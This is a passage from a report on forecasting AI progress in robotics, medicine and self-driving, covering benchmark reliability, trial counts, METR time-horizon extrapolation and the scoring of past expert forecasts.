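Both are now somewhat out of date. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then reached 43% by late November. Performance on precision tasks showed no measurable progress in that year, but improved sharply in the next three months.

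Household chores remain much harder for general models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, with five practice runs at each of ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, including every attempt to play a melody on a toy piano and to fit a part onto a cart. Across all the models, however, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry went into the washing machine. Astra's overall score of 71 out of 100, which includes partial credit, is therefore almost useless for forecasting progress on robots that do laundry.

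Other late-2026 tests show a similar split between understanding a task and carrying it out. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which four language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a pan but held it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical handling on Robots' Last Exam, which is based on real jobs such as making coffee.

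Physical Intelligence trained its robots on demonstrations of folding, whereas the humanoid test gave general models five practice runs at loading a machine, so these results don't show that robots have gotten worse at folding laundry. The 12.4% figure is probably too low for today's best systems, but the late-2026 results give little reason to stop classifying furniture assembly as early-stage research.

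### How many trials are enough

If a robot folds 19 of 20 shirts, its observed success rate is 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%, or from one failure in four shirts to one in a thousand. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time would fold at least 19 shirts in about 2.4% of such tests, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would fail at least once in about 2% of them.

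To show high reliability, a robot needs a long run without failures. The 3/n rule used for the medical pilots is a shortcut for this calculation. If a robot's true reliability is r, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is rⁿ. Testers usually want that chance to be at most 5% for any robot below the required standard, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(r)

The table applies this to shirts. The times assume 40 shirts an hour, the speed Rivière and Denain report for one of DYNA's robots.

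| Reliability to show | Attempts needed with no failures | Time | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 minutes | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 1.5 hours | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 7.5 hours | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | 75 hours | about 4,740 |

Demonstrating each extra nine of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, takes ten times as many attempts. If an attempt takes five minutes including the reset, RoboColosseum's 10,000 hours allow 120,000 attempts. That is enough to show 99.9% reliability for only one model on each of 40 tasks, and only if it never fails.

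Most published tests are far smaller. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on programs that a language model wrote for a two-armed robot. The overall success rate of 92% is fairly precise, with an uncertainty range of about 88% to 95%. But the robot attempted each of the eight tasks only 30 times, and even 30 successes out of 30 would leave room for a true failure rate of nearly 10%. DYNA's day-long run of more than 850 napkins is much more informative. Its 99.4% success rate implies about five failures, enough to conclude that the robot was not yet 99.9% reliable at folding napkins.

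This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and represent the conditions in the forecast. Three thousand attempts with the same shirt on the same table show only that the robot can fold that shirt on that table. Benjie Holson, who designed the humanoid challenges, warned in Scientific American that a change of table, lighting or sock might be enough to make a robot fail. For a household forecast, the number of homes can matter more than the number of shirts. A robot that works in all ten homes where a company tests it could still fail in about a quarter of homes.

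### From medical exams to clinical conversations

Medical benchmarks usually have enough trials, because a language model can answer thousands of questions overnight. A more likely problem is that they don't resemble the event being forecast.

For years the standard benchmark was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Google's Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% correctly in late 2022, and its Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in 2023. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% this year, getting only 40 of 1,273 questions wrong. Some of those errors may be due to faults in the test. A Stanford HAI chart of invalid questions gives MedQA a figure of 23%, which seems to apply only to the 50 most suspicious questions, not the whole test. The chart's axis reads "Precision@50", which normally means the share of those 50 that are faulty, or about 11 or 12 questions here. A dozen faulty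 questions would be a large fraction of 40, so a further rise in the score would mean very little.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, resembles a consultation more than an exam does. The model being tested writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria and gave each between −10 and +10 points. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

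Suppose a man describes crushing chest pain, and the physicians award 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 each for explaining why, asking what medicines he takes and using plain language. They deduct 8 for telling him to wait until morning. A reply that does everything right except mention the ambulance earns 15 of 25 points, or 60%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when HealthBench came out, also averaged 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. A model with an average of 60% may therefore be usually helpful but sometimes leave out the most important advice.

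On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, o3 scored 32% and GPT-5 reached 46% in August 2025. The hard set left more room to improve than MedQA, but these scores are over a year old, so a forecaster should look up the latest ones. HealthBench also has weaknesses on the other checks. Its conversations are public, so they can end up in training data. Scores are comparable only if the grading model stays the same. Longer replies also have more chances to meet a criterion, even if a frightened patient would not finish reading them.

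*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measures harm more directly. Experts judged how much harm each possible recommendation could do in 100 real cases where primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The worst of the 31 language models tested made severely harmful recommendations in about 22% of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. Models' safety scores correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with their scores on existing benchmarks, so those benchmarks accounted for less than half of the variation in safety. The ChatGPT Health triage test described earlier found a similar weakness in emergencies.

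All of these tests score only the model's reply. They don't measure whether the patient mentioned the right symptom, whether anyone followed the advice or whether the patient got better. The patient studies in the previous section measured some of this and found much smaller gains than the exam scores suggest.

### Turning a score into a probability

A forecaster has to convert a benchmark score into the units of the forecast event, because a score of 95% does not mean a 95% chance that the event will happen. If a robot folds 95% of shirts correctly and a load contains 20, it will fold a whole load correctly only about 36% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and it can't fix its mistakes. To finish 90% of loads, as the field criterion for laundry requires, it would need to fold about 99.5% of items correctly.

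Medical scores need a similar conversion. Suppose an AI system catches 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. In a test where half the X-rays show pneumonia, 90% of its alarms are right. In a hospital where only 5% do, the same system produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 X-rays. Only 32% of its alarms are then right, so doctors might stop trusting it.

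Next, the forecaster estimates how likely the event was before the new score came out, ideally from how often earlier systems at this level went on to work in the field. She then updates:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this score if the event will happen ÷ chance of this score if it won't)

Suppose she gives a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that robots will meet the laundry field criterion by the end of 2028. An independent laboratory then reports that a robot folded 95 of 100 items in an unfamiliar home. She thinks such a result had an 80% chance of appearing by now if robots will meet the criterion by the deadline, and a 30% chance if they won't. Her new odds are 0.25 × 80/30, or 0.67, which gives a probability of 40%.

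If the company had picked the home and practised there, the result would have been fairly likely either way. If the two chances were 80% and 60%, her forecast would rise only to 25%. The five checks are useful mainly because they help her estimate these chances. Even a very high score on a benchmark that developers have trained on changes the forecast very little.

Sometimes she shouldn't convert the score at all. A RoboArena rating contains no success rate, and a score near 0% or 100% can't distinguish a system that is almost ready from one that is years away. A benchmark is also the wrong starting point if something other than the system's ability decides the outcome. Penda's clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of the tool's red warnings, though most of the warnings were sound. Someone forecasting the health of Penda's patients would learn more from a change in the share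 of warnings followed than from another point on a medical exam.

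## Extrapolating a trend from one field to another

To forecast when robots or medical AI will reach a higher level, a forecaster needs a rate of improvement as well as a current benchmark score, but neither field has many years of comparable scores. Many people therefore use the rate from language models. METR compared growth rates across fields in 2025, and enough time has now passed to check two of the trends it found.

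### How METR compared the fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time horizon measure from software to other kinds of tasks. METR used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AI systems and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take a person. The benchmarks covered science questions, competition maths, programming, computer use, video and driving. The table shows where some of the human times came from. Thomas Kwa is a METR researcher.

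| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | Kwa's typical times when he practised for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles |
| MATH | Competition maths | Kwa's attempts at 28 problems, of which he solved 24 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | The average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Small jobs on a desktop computer | The length of human demonstrations |
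| Video-MME | Questions about videos | The length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software | Distance, assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

Some of these times are little better than educated guesses. METR also adjusted a few to account for human failures. People complete only about 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided the demonstration times by 0.72, which raises a two-minute time to about 2.8 minutes.

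METR then fitted the same kind of curve as in its software study, with one addition:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

As before, p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, β is the slope and h is the time horizon. The new term, c, is the chance of guessing correctly, which is zero for open questions and one quarter for questions with four options. On four-option questions where t equals h, a system should score 62.5%, because it solves half of them and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest.

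Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the systems on it had a β below 0.25, because length barely affects success when β is that low.

When a benchmark reports separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR can look for the horizon h and the β that best fit them. Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which can't determine two unknowns. In those cases, METR assumed β was 0.6 and searched for the h at which the curve's average prediction matched the published score.

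Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. If the slope, β, is assumed to be 0.6, a score of 50% implies a horizon of 4 minutes, 70% implies about 13 minutes, and 90% implies about 77 minutes, nearly five times the length of the longest task. If the true slope were 1.2, 90% would imply only 29 minutes. So the shortcut is least reliable for the best systems, which set the trend. METR saw this on LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is much steeper than 0.6 and the shortcut exaggerated the growth. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the original horizons and usually within 25%.

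Driving doesn't divide into tasks, so METR instead used data from a website where Tesla owners log disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over from the software. An hour of driving without one counts as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half when t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k.

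Fortune (2025) reported in July that the latest version needed a safety-critical disengagement about every 340 miles. At METR's assumed speeds, 170 city miles and 170 highway miles take 8.5 hours, so the horizon would be just under six hours. Counting less serious disengagements too would shorten it.

### What METR found

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
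| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla driving | Not directly comparable, because of the different method | About 20 months, or 0.6 doublings a year |

Software was typical of its group, with horizons of about 100 minutes that doubled roughly every four months. No field showed clear signs of slowing down. Horizons grew fastest on Mock AIME, a set of maths contest problems, where they doubled about every three months, nearly seven times as fast as in Tesla driving.

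Computer use was roughly two years behind reasoning and software. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the lag. OSWorld found them in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures, often after the model had correctly described what it needed to do. Robots have a similar gap between planning and movement.

METR did not measure medicine and reported no trend for robots that handle objects. It described in an appendix how to time the simulated tasks in RLBench but drew no conclusions from them. In a later post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. This estimate covers one chore and one model, so it gives a rough starting level but no growth rate.

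### The lag formula

To estimate how far one field trails another, divide the leader's horizon by the follower's to get the gap. Each time the follower's horizon doubles, it covers one factor of two, so it needs log₂(gap) doublings to reach the leader's current level:

lag = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A 64-fold gap is six doublings. If the follower's doubling time is four months, it reaches the leader's current level in two years. If its doubling time is 20 months, it takes ten years. METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind fits the formula, because a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each.

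The doubling time in the formula has to be that of the field that is behind. Language model progress affects the forecast only by setting the target and providing a guess at how fast that field will improve. If the guess is wrong, the error grows with the field's distance from the target.

The formula also gives the time to reach the leader's current level, but the leader keeps improving. If both fields double every four months, a 64-fold gap stays 64-fold and the lag stays at two years, as in the fixed-lag hypothesis from the start of the report. If the leader doubles every four months and the follower every 20, the gap grows to about 340-fold within a year.

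The same error in the gap shifts a forecast by more time in a slow field. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That amounts to about five months in a field where horizons double every four months, and two years in one where they double every 20 months.

### Forecasting a field nobody has measured

A forecaster with no growth rate for a field can assume that its rate comes from the same distribution as the rates estimated for other fields. METR's write-up supports four approximate doubling times: 3 months for maths contests, 4 for software, 4 for computer use and 20 for Tesla driving. The computer-use figure is inferred from METR's statement that it grew at a similar rate to software.

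Growth rates differ by multiples, so it makes sense to average the logarithms of the doubling times. The range for a new field is then

exp(m ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms and n is the number of fields. For an 80% range with four fields, k is 1.64. It comes from the t-distribution, which gives wider ranges when there are few measurements. The central estimate is 5.6 months, and the range runs from about 1.1 to 27 months.

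The hypothetical robots from the start of the report had a horizon of 4 minutes and needed 3.9 doublings to reach an hour. The pooled rate gives a central forecast of 22 months, with an 80% range from four months to almost nine years. The range is this wide because four growth rates are weak evidence about a fifth. A much narrower range would require evidence from robotics itself.

The forecaster can test this method by hiding one field, forecasting it from the other three and comparing the result with the measurement.

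| Hidden field | Forecast doubling time | 80% range | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths contests | 6.8 months | 0.9 to 52 months | 3 months |
| Software | 6.2 months | 0.7 to 58 months | 4 months |
| Computer use | 6.2 months | 0.7 to 58 months | 4 months |
| Tesla driving | 3.6 months | 2.5 to 5.2 months | 20 months |

Three of the four ranges contain the measured value, about what 80% ranges should achieve. But those three ranges are so wide that they would contain almost any plausible value. The failure, for driving, is more informative. Maths, software and computer use all happen on a screen and improve at similar rates, so they produce a narrow range. Driving, the only field in the pool that involves moving through the physical world, falls far outside it. A 2025 forecaster who knew only the screen-based trends would have expected driving to improve more than five times as fast as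 it had.

Driving should therefore get more weight than its one-quarter share of the pool in forecasts for household robots, and less in forecasts for diagnosis from written cases, which uses the same models as the reasoning benchmarks. Playground's robot ratings can't be added to the pool because they measure the odds of beating another model rather than the length of task a robot can complete.

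The test is fair only if the forecaster hides everything closely related to the target. In its software data, METR (2026) removed a whole family of similar tasks for each AI system, refitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing scores. Of the curves it tried, one with the same slope for every system predicted best, so letting the slope vary only added noise. For computer use, the forecaster would have to hide both OSWorld and WebArena, a similar benchmark based on websites. The model would also have to be simple, because four growth rates are too few to fit a complex one.

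### Computer use since 2025

In March 2025 the horizon for computer use was about two minutes, roughly 50 times shorter than the 100 minutes or so in software. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 27 minutes by June 2026.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced a harder benchmark that June, gives scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on both short and long tasks. The model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the original benchmark, whose tasks take people about two minutes. On 108 new tasks with a median human time of 1.6 hours, it fully completed 20.6%. METR's shortcut gives a rough horizon for each score if every task is treated as taking the median time:

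- **Short tasks:** about 13 minutes
- **Long tasks:** about 20 minutes

Both are a little below the extrapolated 27 minutes, and they imply a doubling time of about five months instead of four. That is a good result for a trend based on such rough data.

The lag also stayed close to two years. Interpolating between the software horizons given earlier suggests that language models passed 13 to 20 minutes in the first half of 2024, a little over two years before computer use did. The gap in horizons probably widened from 50-fold to about 70- to 110-fold because software progress sped up. The fixed-lag hypothesis predicts both results, but the horizons are uncertain enough that a slowly growing lag would fit about as well.

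Results for individual tasks look worse than the overall trend. A model with a 20-minute horizon should complete about half of all 20-minute tasks. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 overall, completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. On 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, the AI systems earned less than 30% of the available credit.

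Some of these tasks require quick reactions. A person closes a moving pop-up window without thinking, but a model working from screenshots clicks where the window used to be. A robot would have the same trouble with a sliding cup. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends in software time horizons "transfer only partially" to computer use.

More recent scores broadly fit the trend. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the best general model at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best specialised system at 90.2%, so scores on the short tasks have little room left to rise. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 as fully completing 41.7% of the long tasks. METR's shortcut converts that to a horizon of about 65 minutes, within the 38 to 76 minutes that the 2025 trend gives for August to December 2026. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and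 the grading for this run.

### Self-driving since 2025

METR's driving trend turned out to be much too slow. Roth analysed data from the Tesla owners' website up to June 2026 in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. Version 13.2.9 of the software, released in May 2025, averaged 395 miles per critical disengagement. At METR's rate of 0.6 doublings a year, that average would have risen to about 620 miles by June 2026. Version 14 actually averaged about 1,950 miles, more than three times as many. Over those 13 months, the distance doubled roughly every 5.6 months.

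A driving specialist's forecast was somewhat more accurate than the trend. Before version 14 came out, a writer at Electrek expected an improvement from about 400 miles to between 800 and 1,200. One heavily used build of version 14 averaged 1,051 miles, which is within that range, but the June figure was well above it.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because critical disengagements are now rare. An early build of version 14 seemed to average 9,300 city miles between them, but that figure came from a small group of drivers. When Tesla released the next build widely, the average fell sharply, and some observers concluded that the software had got worse. Roth looked at 17 people who had driven both version 13 and version 14 and found no sign of a decline.

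Changes in where people drive can also distort the trend. An earlier Fortune article (2025) examined an apparently dramatic improvement in the same data. In city driving alone, the distance between critical interventions had risen from 21 miles to 40, less than one doubling. A forecaster should therefore extrapolate city and highway driving separately, just as a medical forecaster should separate routine cases from emergencies.

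Crash data point the other way. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that crashes have been rising faster than miles driven. From January to September 2026, crashes with an airbag deployment rose 186% from a year earlier on non-highway roads and 160% on highways. This is partly because city streets now make up 42% of the miles, up from 36%. Drivers may also be paying less attention. A driver who trusts the car takes over less often, which raises the miles between disengagements even if the software hasn't improved.

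There is also the question of whether Tesla represents the field. METR noted that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was probably far ahead but did not publish the data needed to calculate its horizon. By Roth's estimate, Waymo was managing the equivalent of about 48,000 miles between critical disengagements when it removed its safety drivers. Tesla's 1,950 miles leave a 24.6-fold gap, or 4.6 doublings. The lag formula then gives very different dates depending on the growth rate:

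| Doubling time | Source | Tesla reaches Waymo's level |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months | The past year's improvement | August 2028 |
| 0.97 years | Roth's fit to about four years of data, weighted towards recent versions | Late 2030 |
| 20 months | METR's 2025 trend | Early 2034 |

Roth's 90% range of 2030 to 2033 is probably too narrow, because his range for the mileage spans a factor of about 100 by 2032, which equals more than six years of progress at his growth rate.

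A forecaster can now update the pool of doubling times to 3 months for maths contests, the current 3.6 for software, 5 for computer use and Roth's 11.6 for driving. The central estimate is then 5 months, with an 80% range of about 1.7 to 15 months. For the hypothetical robots, the forecast becomes 20 months, with a range from a little over six months to about five years. The original, wider range also included the rapid improvement in driving, which a forecast based only on the old driving trend would have missed.

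### When task length is the wrong measure

The approach assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which isn't always true. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is meaningless. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

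The assumption that longer tasks are harder can also fail for robots. Catching a falling glass takes a person less than a second and wiping a large table takes minutes, but catching the glass may be harder for a robot. Before using time horizons for robots, a forecaster should time people on a range of chores and check that robots succeed less often as the chores get longer. METR's cut-off is a reasonable minimum, with the odds of failure rising by a factor of at least 1.28 each time the task length doubles.

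In medicine the assumption looks even weaker. A rare disease can take no longer to describe than a common one, and a doctor may reach the wrong diagnosis quickly. Extrapolating the odds of a correct answer directly makes more sense. In the MedQA scores given earlier, those odds rose from about 2 to 1 in late 2022 to about 31 to 1 in 2026. That is almost four doublings in a little under four years, or about one a year.

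Two more years at that rate would bring the score to about 99.2%, roughly the most a perfect model could score if a dozen questions are faulty.

### Selected fields and changing speeds

The fields in the pool are not a random sample, because researchers usually build a benchmark when they expect progress on it soon. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. It also points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the US are management and nursing, and that existing benchmarks mostly leave out the skills these jobs need. A pool that included comforting a frightened patient or turning a patient in bed might show much slower growth, so a forecaster should extend the slow end of the range more than the fast end.

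Growth rates also change. Progress in self-driving sped up soon after METR had measured it as the slowest field. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the software trend, predicted that the fast doubling of 2024 and 2025 would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of AI companies' computing power. The reasoning was plausible, but the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown so far.

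Past data often can't reveal such a change in advance. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's data equally well, but their forecasts were very different. Steady exponential growth had models reaching a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033 (95% range), while a curve that keeps accelerating gave mid-2028 to early 2032. *How to game the METR plot* adds that progress in 2025 was mainly at horizons between one and four hours, where METR's original set had only 14 tasks. Most robot and medical trends have even less data, so choosing the curve that fits best is unlikely to help.

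### From 50% success to 99%

A 50% success rate is far too low for a robot that carries hot soup or a system that prescribes drugs. The curve can convert a 50% horizon to the horizon at any other success rate. If a task can't be solved by guessing, a success rate of p requires the 50% horizon to exceed the task's length by ln(p / (1 − p)) / β doublings. With β at 0.6, 99% success takes 7.7 doublings, so the 50% horizon has to be about 200 times as long as the task.

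METR's driving method assumes a constant failure rate instead, which gives a smaller multiple. The table shows the longest task a system can complete at each success rate if its 50% horizon is one hour.

| Success rate | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.2 seconds | 5 seconds |

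Adding this requirement to the lag formula gives

time = doubling time × (log₂(task length / current horizon) + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

The hypothetical robots need 3.9 doublings to succeed half the time at an hour-long job, and 11.6 to succeed 99% of the time. At the pooled doubling time of five months, they would reach 50% in 20 months and 99% in nearly five years. At Roth's rate for driving, reaching 99% would take about 11 years.

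These figures are only a guide, because nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. Even the 80% horizons are disputed. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's are about ten times too long, because they describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length, while real work includes unusually hard ones. But METR's own alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

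Developers can also reach high reliability faster than the formula implies by having a robot practise a narrow task, as Generalist did with GEN-1. The formula is more relevant to a robot that has to handle whatever it finds in a new home.

Even a very reliable system can be dangerous if a person has to catch its rare failures. At 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to step in about six times. Electrek writes that when a system works almost perfectly, "drivers trust it just enough to stop paying attention". The physicians assessing skin conditions made a similar mistake.

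## Scoring forecasts, with language models as the test case

Researchers have been making forecasts about language models since at least 2016, and many of those forecasts can now be scored. Their accuracy gives some idea of how far to trust the same methods in robotics and medicine. A forecast that household robots will be 99% reliable in five years, for example, cannot be scored yet.

### Four ways to score a forecast

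In the table, p is the stated probability of an event.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't; lower is better | Overall accuracy |
| Logarithmic score | Average of ln p for events that happened and ln(1 − p) for events that didn't; closer to zero is better | Forecasts that were nearly certain and wrong |
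| Calibration curve | Group forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the events in each group happened | The probabilities at which a forecaster is over- or underconfident |
| Signed timing error | Forecast date minus actual date | Whether the forecaster expected progress too late (positive) or too early (negative) |

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. The two calibrated forecasters from the first section do better. Of their 100 questions, 30 turned out "yes". The forecaster who always answers 30% scores 0.21, and the one who sorts the questions into 90% and 15% groups scores 0.12. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) divides the Brier score into calibration and resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the whole gap between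 their scores comes from resolution.

The logarithmic score penalizes tiny probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does when the event happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a surgical robot a 1% chance of injuring a patient this year, another gives it 0.1%, and the robot injures a patient. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for rare harms, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. Some contests shift the scale to make it easier to read. *Crystal Ball Cup*, a small forecasting competition, subtracts ln 0.5 so that a 50% forecast earns zero.

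Neither score shows whether a forecaster was early or late. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note that research on foresight has focused on accuracy and mostly left out time. The signed timing error measures how early or late a forecast was, but it can be calculated only for events that have happened. If a forecaster expected ten milestones in 2025, and five came in 2024 while the other five still haven't come, her errors so far average one year too late, even though half of her forecasts were too early.

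### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

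Four of the AI results surprised almost everyone. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The Brier scores treat each result as a yes-or-no event that happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
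| MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

For MATH, the experts' score is (1 − 0.214)², or 0.62, and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.093)², or 0.82. Both groups scored far worse on all four results than they would have by answering 50%.

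Both groups were badly wrong on the olympiad. The experts' advantage there was their smallest under the Brier score but their largest under the logarithmic score, because their probability was nearly four times as high as the other group's.

This table includes only results that happened, so it can't show that the experts were better forecasters. Someone who had given 90% to every bold prediction about technology would have beaten both groups on it. Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

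The experts' optimism made their climate forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, and the real total was 0.01 million. So the more optimistic group was more accurate on language models but less accurate on industrial equipment. Moving every technology forecast earlier because of the AI results would have made the climate forecasts worse. The same correction could easily make robotics forecasts worse, because robots also have to be built and installed.

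Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple algorithms. These algorithms are less suited to a field that suddenly speeds up, as self-driving did after 2025.

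Experts may also learn faster from surprises in their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. In the first year, scores on benchmarks such as MATH were far higher than most forecasters thought likely. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

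### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The 2016 survey covers a longer period. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 machine learning researchers, 21% of the 1,634 contacted. All had published at one of two leading conferences in 2015. The survey asked when 32 milestones, from writing Python code to folding laundry, would become feasible, and at least 24 people answered about each milestone.

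Half of the questions in Grace and colleagues' survey used a "fixed probability" format, which asked how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, such as 50%. The others fixed the number of years and asked for the probability. The two formats often gave inconsistent answers. For example, researchers gave a median of ten years for AI to have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, but gave a 27.5% chance of it happening within ten years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

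Levermore (2023) scored the fixed-probability answers 6.5 years after the survey. He used the probabilities for 5.5 years because the survey called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year. He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened, about as many as the experts expected, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. He then tested how the result would have changed if the experts had given different dates.

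| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 (0.27 in the detailed results) |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| The experts' actual dates | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

These results suggest that the experts had no strong tendency to be early or late overall, but the results are weaker evidence of skill. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, but not which ten, could have given each a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The shuffled score comes from a single random draw, and the average over all possible shuffles is only about 0.27. The experts did have some idea of which milestones would come first, but less than the table suggests.

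Levermore's rounding also affects the score. He mostly rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, which gives this calibration curve:

| Rounded probability | Milestones | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The experts look underconfident in the first row partly because many forecasts well above 10% were scored as 10%. For example, they gave Python code a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten. A straight line between those points gives 24% at 5.5 years, but Levermore scored it as 10%. Rounding can also change the comparison between dates. With every date 1.5 times later, the score would be 0.27 if forecasts below 10% count as zero, and 0.24 if they count as 10%.

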